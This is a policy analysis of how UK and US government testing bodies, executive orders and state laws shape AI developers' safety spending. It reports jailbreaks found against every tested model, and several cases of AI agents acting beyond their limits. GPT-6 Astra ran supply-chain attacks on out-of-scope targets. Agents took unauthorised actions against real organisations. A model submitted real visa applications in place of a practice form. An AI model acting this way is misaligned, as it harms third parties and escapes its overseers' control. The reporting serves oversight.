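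A trial with people without a scientific background had a more troubling result. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.25, and 4.7 times those odds would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent. Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, although AISI also reports that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

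The safeguard results bear most directly on safety investment. AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's protections across a range of harmful requests, for every system it tested. The effort required varied enormously, which AISI attributes mostly to how much work and money companies had put into building, testing and deploying their defences. More capable models were hardly any better protected, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. The time experts need to break a company's safeguards is therefore a rough outside measure of what its safety spending has achieved.

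This measure is fragile, though. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours comes from comparing just two models on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Better attacks can shorten the time needed to break a safeguard even if the company spends as much as before.

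The *Trends Report* does not identify the company behind each model, so customers cannot use it to avoid the developer with the weakest safeguards, and investors cannot ask that developer's managers to explain the weakness. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it removes most of the reputational pressure that publication could create. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the report as data for decision-makers, without policy recommendations.

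AISI also warns that its results are a snapshot, that success on controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world, and that it may underestimate the most a model can do. It promised regular editions, but in late November 2026, almost a year later, its list of publications still showed no second one. AISI had instead published a series of findings on individual, named models.

### The cyber findings of 2026

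The *Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and called this an upper bound. By May 2026 AISI had found that the length was doubling "every few months", that the pace had quickened, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Over a year, the length grows about 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months and eight times if it doubles every four. If the true figure were four months, a company that planned its safeguards around the older estimate would have prepared for about a quarter of the year's increase.

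Part of the change may come from the tests themselves. AISI found that the limit it sets on a model's computing power during a test affects both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A tester who raises the limit from one year to the next will record faster progress than one who keeps it fixed.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In December 2025 it reported that models rarely got past the first stage of one nine-stage range. By spring 2026 two models had completed a different range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first. The second, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are enough to show that GPT-5.5 can complete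 the range but too few to show how often, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. On AISI's separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent, Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, 52.4 per cent.

In September AISI reported on whether models stay within their instructions. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it had given the model a simulated security test with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside the scope of the test. The rate was 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to make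 the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

AISI regards the possibility that Astra recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it as the main weakness of the result. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Some of the attacks may therefore be due to a badly designed reply, though Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

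AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, a network that was better defended than The Last Ones and had no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but on 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

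The conditions favoured the models, which ran without their usual cyber safeguards on a network that no security team was watching. A configuration error also let them start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and unlike those of most real organisations.

The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber defence, then issued advice for potential victims. It told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated and to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If organisations follow this advice, the finding will have increased safety spending by banks, hospitals and ministries, but not by the companies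 that built the models.

### What developers changed

OpenAI's 2025 post on its work with CAISI and AISI is among the more detailed accounts from a developer. OpenAI says the collaboration strengthened its safeguards, and it lists joint attacks on its protections against biological misuse and quick repairs of the weaknesses that testers found. The repair described in most detail fixed a weakness that CAISI found, while AISI's contribution is harder to isolate. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, since the alternative is regulation.

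AISI has reportedly found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, which the developer fixed before launch. In another case, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. Davies said of companies in general that they "actually strengthen their system with us". The Trends Report links the improvement in biological safeguards to extra training, real-time monitoring and a greater effort by companies to find and close jailbreaks. AISI helped with that effort but does not estimate how much of the improvement came from its own work.

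None of these accounts gives the cost of a fix. Some fixes, such as closing a single loophole, were probably cheap. Others can be expensive for as long as the model is in use, because a monitoring program needs computing power to check every exchange. A series of small fixes could therefore raise a company's safety spending without any manager deciding to increase the budget.

The accounts do not mention a delayed release either. The release of GPT-6 Astra is a useful test because AISI examined the model beforehand and found something serious. When OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August, it still described government testing as a future step, so AISI's results cannot have caused that pause. OpenAI based the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity on its own investigation. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its finding on 28 September. OpenAI may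 have seen the result earlier and decided that its safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test, were enough to block the behaviour.

OpenAI cancelled the release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over the same kind of failure that AISI had found in its predecessor. AISI's work may have made OpenAI look harder for the problem, but the company has not said so, and the Hugging Face attack had already given it a strong reason to look.

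Public evidence that AISI's findings lead to repairs of particular models is thus much stronger than evidence that they change a company's plans or budget. AISI has begun to examine company practices as well as models. By July 2026 one of its teams was testing the systems frontier developers use to monitor their own AI agents, and in October AISI set out the technical practices it thinks these companies most urgently need. A company that followed such advice would have to change how it supervises all its models, which would probably cost more than repairing one.

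### Paying for research directly

AISI can also add to safety research without developers' cooperation. Its Alignment Project funds outside research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to these projects, the average grant would be £450,000. An earlier programme on protecting society from AI failures offered up to £200,000 per project and made 20 awards in April 2025.

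Such grants can fund research that no company has a commercial reason to do, but they are small by the industry's standards. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, £27 million is about $36 million, or 0.4 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Academic teams that need to experiment on the largest models will still depend on developers for access.

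Public funding could lead companies to cut their own research. There is no sign of this at OpenAI, where documented safety work grew during 2026. That growth is weak evidence about the grants' effect, however, because they are too small to matter to a company of that size.

The government has also obtained money from developers. LBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million to a new British biosecurity laboratory, alongside £100 million from the state. The laboratory is separate from AISI and will develop medical defences against new pathogens. These defences would limit the damage if someone used AI to make a biological weapon, but they would not make either company's models safer, so whether the money counts as safety investment depends on the definition. No law required the companies to contribute, and their maximum contribution is more than seven times the total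 for the Alignment Project.

### Candour without compulsion

The main argument for voluntary access is that companies show more to a partner than they would to an inspector. OpenAI let AISI test Astra with its cyber filters off, and several developers have let the institute attack their internal monitoring systems. A company that feared a fine might hand over only what the law required and have lawyers review every answer. In its 2024 account of its methods, AISI described itself as a "constructive partner" that gives companies feedback they can use before a model reaches the public.

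A partner can stop cooperating, but in this case a foreign government interrupted the testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. On 12 October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), this followed work with developers and the US government. A British law requiring testing might not have prevented the interruption, since it could not force an American company to defy its own government. It could have barred untested models from the British market, but that would also have deprived British users of them.

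Developers might also limit access because of concerns about AISI's own security. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, published an account and tightened its security. A legal right of access would make such an incident less likely to end the testing, but it would not change the danger of running powerful models with their safeguards off.

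### The missing bill

The Labour Party came to power in 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) criticised the government for not introducing a bill. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation and a single regulator.

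The only bill before the House of Commons that specifically targets the most powerful AI systems comes from a backbencher, Alex Sobel. It would ban artificial superintelligence and restrict the resources that could contribute to it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Backbenchers' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to make much progress without government support.

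Ministers have preferred to keep legislation in reserve. In the speech that announced the return of access, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government is considering amending a cybersecurity bill to require organisations to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to essential-service operators that suffer an attack.

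The LabourList article suggests making AISI the regulator. That would give its findings legal force, but it could also make companies less open with AISI, because they would know that anything they showed its testers might lead to a penalty. Parliament could reduce this problem by leaving testing to AISI and giving enforcement to a separate body, although companies would still worry about what the two shared with each other.

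AISI has had a more visible effect on the prime minister than on any company's budget. In late November 2026 it wrote to Burnham warning of growing risks, including AI development with little or no human involvement. A commentator cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* says the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions made Burnham take the subject seriously. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks, and asked companies to work with AISI.

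Anthropic announced its pretraining delay just after the call to Amodei, but the company had already mentioned a delay in its October prospectus, so the timing alone doesn't show that the call prompted it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham wants G20 countries to agree on AI safeguards during Britain's presidency in 2027, including checks by independent experts on how developers manage risk. Companies could still decline those checks unless governments wrote them into law or made them a condition of selling a model.

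## The US federal programme: model tests, a classified benchmark, a risk report and a voluntary accord

Neither the US nor Britain has a statute that obliges frontier developers to hand over a model for testing. The US government has more ways to press them, though, because most of the leading developers are American. It can restrict their exports, refuse to buy their products or call their chief executives to the White House.

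The US federal programme has four parts. CAISI tests individual models, and Executive Order 14409 adds a classified test of hacking ability. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report on risks across the whole field. Six companies have promised in a voluntary accord to set up checks on themselves.

### CAISI's tests and the end of its public reports

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses CAISI, and promised access to their major new models before and after release. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the Anthropic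 and OpenAI agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI published some of its findings until June 2026, when the administration stopped it from releasing model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Commerce Department had already removed the details of the three newer agreements from its website in May, without explanation. Testing seems to have continued, since two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that it had. But outsiders lost the simplest way to check what CAISI had found and whether a developer had responded.

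The centre has also lost most of its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Paul Christiano, who led the centre's safety work from 2024, is now only an adviser, according to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). This turnover could make developers less open with the centre. They have to trust its testers with unreleased models, and Burns's removal gave them reason to wonder whether politics would affect the tests.

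By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits an executive order of 29 September that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026).

A change in who the centre's officials report to may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

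In November two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Findings sent straight to the president's staff are more likely to lead to action against a company, but the company is less likely to accept them as neutral technical evidence.

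Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they count different things. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, which is the regular allocation. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026, because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that covers two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer reports that AISI's budget is almost six times as large as CAISI's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year, so the outlets differ only about the American loan. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

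AISI has also been more visible than CAISI in developers' documents. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies did not mention. An earlier CAISI finding did lead to a repair that OpenAI described in 2025.

AISI and CAISI have equally little legal power over developers, but AISI has more influence within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer points out that no official in Washington is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

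The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with American car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. A car maker with poor results therefore has to worry about its customers and its regulator, whereas a developer whose model does badly in a CAISI test has to worry about neither unless someone leaks the result.

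According to public information, CAISI's findings have reached developers and led to at least one fix, but there is no public evidence that they changed any developer's safety budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it sees some value in the tests, although it may also prefer a cooperative federal tester to a regulator.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

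In June 2026 the administration showed that it could stop a release without a testing law. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which forced Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

The companies lost release time under both decisions, but Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral part in them. Fall, then CAISI's director, was briefed on the Anthropic model's abilities, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. CAISI's evaluations appear to have had little influence on what happened next. If the decisions had followed from test results, they would be the best American evidence that an official finding can change what a developer does.

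The decision on Anthropic instead came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official pushed for more industry-friendly demands.

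Capability still mattered, since officials would hardly have restricted a model they thought harmless. But they did not need a government test to know that Mythos could hack, because Anthropic had said so in April. CAISI's test could have confirmed the danger or measured it more precisely, but there is no sign that the decision depended on the test.

If test results had been decisive, the government would probably have named a threshold that Anthropic's model had crossed, or a safeguard that would restore access. The government's benchmark for hacking ability was not due until August, so Anthropic had no official standard to prepare for. A developer watching these events could reasonably have concluded that good relations with senior officials protect a release at least as well as better safeguards do.

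### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. It required agencies, within 30 days, to issue binding directives on the security of civilian federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

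Developers come in with section 3, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, considers the most consequential provision for them. It told a group of agencies to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access within 60 days, by 1 August. The arrangement has four steps:

| Step | The government's part | The developer's part |
|---|---|---|
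| Benchmark | Build classified tests of advanced hacking ability and set a threshold | Receive assessments from the government "as appropriate" |
| Designation | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | May ask for a decision on a model still in development |
| Early access | Examine the model under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property | May give access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model |
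| Trusted partners | Help choose who gets the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure | Help choose them |

The NSA's director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST has a consulting role in designing the system but no stated role in deciding which models the system covers. The order does not mention CAISI, although Reuters describes the centre as part of the administration's framework for testing models before release.

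The benchmark covers only hacking. A model could give dangerous help with biological weapons, or automate AI research fast enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, without becoming a covered frontier model. Because a covered designation is a finding about hacking, it would fit OpenAI's framework better than Anthropic's. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks.

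A designation also requires little of a developer. Section 3 gives the government a chance to look at the model and help choose its first users, but it does not require the developer to add a safeguard, fix what the testers find or explain why it did nothing. Any change in safety spending therefore depends on the developer's own framework or on informal pressure.

On AISI's timescales, 30 days would be enough for automated tests and some manual probing, but perhaps not for the longest trials with specialists. Officials may get less time, since 30 days is the maximum. But the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, so the developer may be able to fix problems before public release.

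The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways a voluntary system could leave gaps: major developers might decline to join, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to identify the risks.

Still, the clause limits only section 3, and the government has other powers. Ropes & Gray calls the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". The June restrictions could add to that pressure, because a developer that has seen Anthropic lose access to its own market may think it safer to accept a review than to refuse one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

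Government purchasing could provide a more regular incentive. On 5 June Trump issued a separate memorandum requiring national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Developers that want to sell to these agencies would have to meet whatever standard they apply. But the memorandum's main purpose is to get the most advanced models to national security staff faster, so officials may be reluctant to reject a leading model on safety grounds.

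### What secrecy does to a finding

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* cites an official who confirmed it was finished but gave no details of its contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that draws on Axios. But just before the White House briefed companies in early August, those three and Meta had not seen the framework's details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

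An official argued that the administration did not have to publish something just because it was unclassified. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December. The public knows the outline in the executive order, but not the threshold or the terms that companies accept.

A developer that takes part can still learn something new, because the government may share its assessment. But officials need to share it only "as appropriate", so they could disclose just the conclusion. If engineers learn that a model crossed the threshold but not which attacks it completed, they can't easily tell which ability to restrict.

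Companies that were not at the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, according to Semafor. Tportal reports that the White House will give the criteria and testing methods only to developers and researchers who need them. Other developers won't know the threshold, so they can't build safeguards for it.

Secrecy removes nearly all the potential reputational pressure on developers, as anonymity does in AISI's *Trends Report*. The order does not require the government to name covered models, nor does it require developers to say whether they took part. Developers also cannot easily tell whether a rival's model faced the same test, and a company that suspects others are getting an easier review will hesitate to delay its own release.

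A secret threshold would also be an awkward basis for a law. Congress could impose a duty tied to covered frontier models, but many companies could not tell in advance whether it applied to them. Secrecy interferes least with direct funding. Under the order, officials are to look for grant money for AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, and an agency can pay for such work without revealing which model prompted it.

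There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a detailed hacking benchmark could show attackers which methods now work, and developers could train their models on the tasks, which would make the scores meaningless. Companies may also show more of their models to officials who promise to keep the results confidential.

These reasons apply more to the tasks than to the verdict. The government could announce that a model was covered without publishing the tasks, and AISI already reports results for named models. Publishing the verdict could still reveal something sensitive, for example by alerting hostile governments to a model worth stealing. But many developers already announce that their models have advanced hacking abilities, so the added risk would often be small.

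The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects less to the secrecy than to the NSA's director both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it. No outside body checks either decision. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, its designers would be the people best placed to notice.

The proposed remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive models early, a term the order does not define.

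This plan would make the test more reliable without revealing it to attackers. It would take time and money, and it would not restore public pressure on developers, because the centres would report to the same agencies. The plan also relies on institutions that already work for those agencies, so it would be less independent of government than of industry.

The Congressional Research Service raises a different concern, that confidential testing would make federal systems an attractive target for hackers because they would hold sensitive information about many advanced models. A developer worried about theft might decline to take part or offer more limited access.

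Little public information is therefore available to answer the four questions about the order. Developers that joined the framework presumably receive some findings, but the order does not require them or the government to report what happened afterwards. No developer has publicly linked an increase in safety spending to a covered designation.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its risk report

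On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and began a 120-day period for its work. The period ends on 12 February 2027.

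Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, under its charter, the Force will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. Its report to the president should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

The Force also agreed to commission a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers. The report will cover three subjects:

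- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- model control and accountability

This is the closest American equivalent to a national assessment of the whole field, and it covers more than the NSA's benchmark. "Model control and accountability" could include the 2026 incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. But the advisers will probably struggle to add much to the scientific evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and AISI's work already cover most of these risks, and the council has less than four months if its findings are to inform the Force's report.

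The report may have more influence than an academic review because it is written for officials who can propose laws, change purchasing rules or direct agencies. To affect safety spending, it would have to change federal policy, and that policy would then have to change what developers do. Even if the president fully accepted the report, developers could leave their budgets unchanged.

The early signs for the first stage are mixed. Participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress,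 so this president or a later one could easily abandon its conclusions.

Who writes the report may also affect how people receive it. Sacks, a venture capitalist, sits on the advisory council and is an outside participant in the Force. He knows the industry well, but critics could argue that he should not help write the findings and also help decide how to respond to them.

Speed is a problem here too. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will roughly double during the Force's 120 days. The advisers could partly avoid this problem by recommending procedures, such as regular tests, which become outdated more slowly than a measurement of one model's abilities.

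### Planned reports of incidents

While the risk report is being prepared, the Force is designing a system for learning about accidents. One case that shaped its early work involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during testing. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

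The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrections. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's undersecretary for research and engineering, is to design the reporting process, which should give the government early warning of break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models.

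Companies are being asked to disclose but have no legal duty to notify the government, and the charter reportedly raises the question of whether they should. Until Congress or an agency creates such a duty, a developer that stays silent risks angering the administration but faces no defined penalty. After the June restrictions, the risk of that anger may be enough to worry a developer.

Incident reports could influence safety spending more than model tests have, as the Hugging Face attack did at OpenAI. The government would need to pass the lessons on so that rivals could correct the same weakness before having their own accidents. Otherwise, the reports would benefit only the company that already knew about the problem.

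The system could also discourage the monitoring it is meant to support. A developer that monitors its agents carefully will find more incidents than one that does not. If the government treats each report as a failure, the careful company will look worse and may have less reason to pay for monitoring. Aviation regulators have dealt with this by offering some protection to people who report their own mistakes. Michael's process would need something similar, or a way to find incidents that companies do not report.

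### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed an accord on 29 September. NDTV Profit reported at the time that the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models and supply much of the computing power that other developers use.

The accord contains four steps. Companies and officials met again in early December to discuss what should happen next, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, gives deadlines for three of the steps:

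1. Companies introduce strong internal controls to track what their AI systems can do.
2. They create internal teams for this work by the end of 2026.
3. They hire independent outside auditors by the end of 2026.
4. They set up an independent committee to oversee the internal teams, with a first meeting by 31 January 2027.

Unlike the other federal instruments, the accord directly calls for companies to spend money on staff and auditors. Outsiders should be able to see in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It is harder to tell whether the accord will increase safety investment. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety teams, tracked their models' abilities and had promised to admit outside evaluators, so they might meet most of the accord's requirements by relabelling existing work. Companies that had done less of this may have to increase their spending.

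The accord also differs from an assessment because no finding triggers its duties. A company must have a team and an auditor whatever its models can do. This avoids arguments about thresholds, but a company need not increase its effort when a model becomes more dangerous. The auditors could recommend more work, but the company could decline to do it.

No law enforces these promises. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on it, as Stan reports. iDNES.cz reports that the independent committee will assess whether companies keep to the accord. Its assessments could put some pressure on companies if it publishes critical findings and its members are hard to remove. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

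The new auditors could also make CAISI's role less clear. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing would have if developers also set up internal evaluations and hired outside experts. Private auditors have more staff and closer access than CAISI could manage with $10 million a year, but developers can limit that access or end the auditors' contracts. CAISI does not depend on developers for income and could check the auditors' work if it had enough authority, but at present it would need the developers' permission.

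If all six companies in the voluntary accord spend similar amounts on auditors and internal teams, none loses much ground to the others, as a developer acting alone might. But each company needs some assurance that its rivals are doing the work, and the accord provides little until the committee begins to report. The accord also gives no protection against competition from companies that stayed out, including developers abroad. Congress could extend the duties to all companies that sell advanced models in the United States, and several bills would partly do this.

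## US state laws and bills in Congress: duties to plan and duties to act on findings

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. These laws let a developer decide whether to spend money on responding to an official finding. In November 2026, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would remove most of that choice. Under the bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the recommendations of a government review before releasing a model.

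### California: write a plan and keep to it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers below that threshold must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they do not need a safety plan.

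California requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Anthropic's framework must therefore address autonomous cyberattacks, although the table of thresholds in the company's own policy has no row for them.

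The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, protection against theft and risks from using a model inside the company. The most important subject for national assessments is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Suppose CAISI found the same weakness in several companies' biological safeguards, and NIST then published a standard for fixing it. Every large developer would have to explain how it approaches that standard. But a developer could say it had considered the standard and preferred its own method, because the statute requires developers to describe their approach to standards, not adopt them. The framework does not have to address a finding that never becomes a standard.

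SB 53 has more force once a developer has made a promise. If a company writes that it will meet a national standard and then fails to, it has broken the law as well as its own policy. This partly fixes a weakness of voluntary frameworks, which companies could previously ignore without legal consequences.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can avoid a violation by keeping its framework vague or by changing it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic dropped its broad commitment to pause. There is no evidence that the statute caused this change, but a lawyer would have had grounds to recommend it. Because OpenAI's competitor clause is part of its framework, OpenAI could relax its safeguards under the clause's conditions and still comply with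 the framework, as SB 53 requires.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

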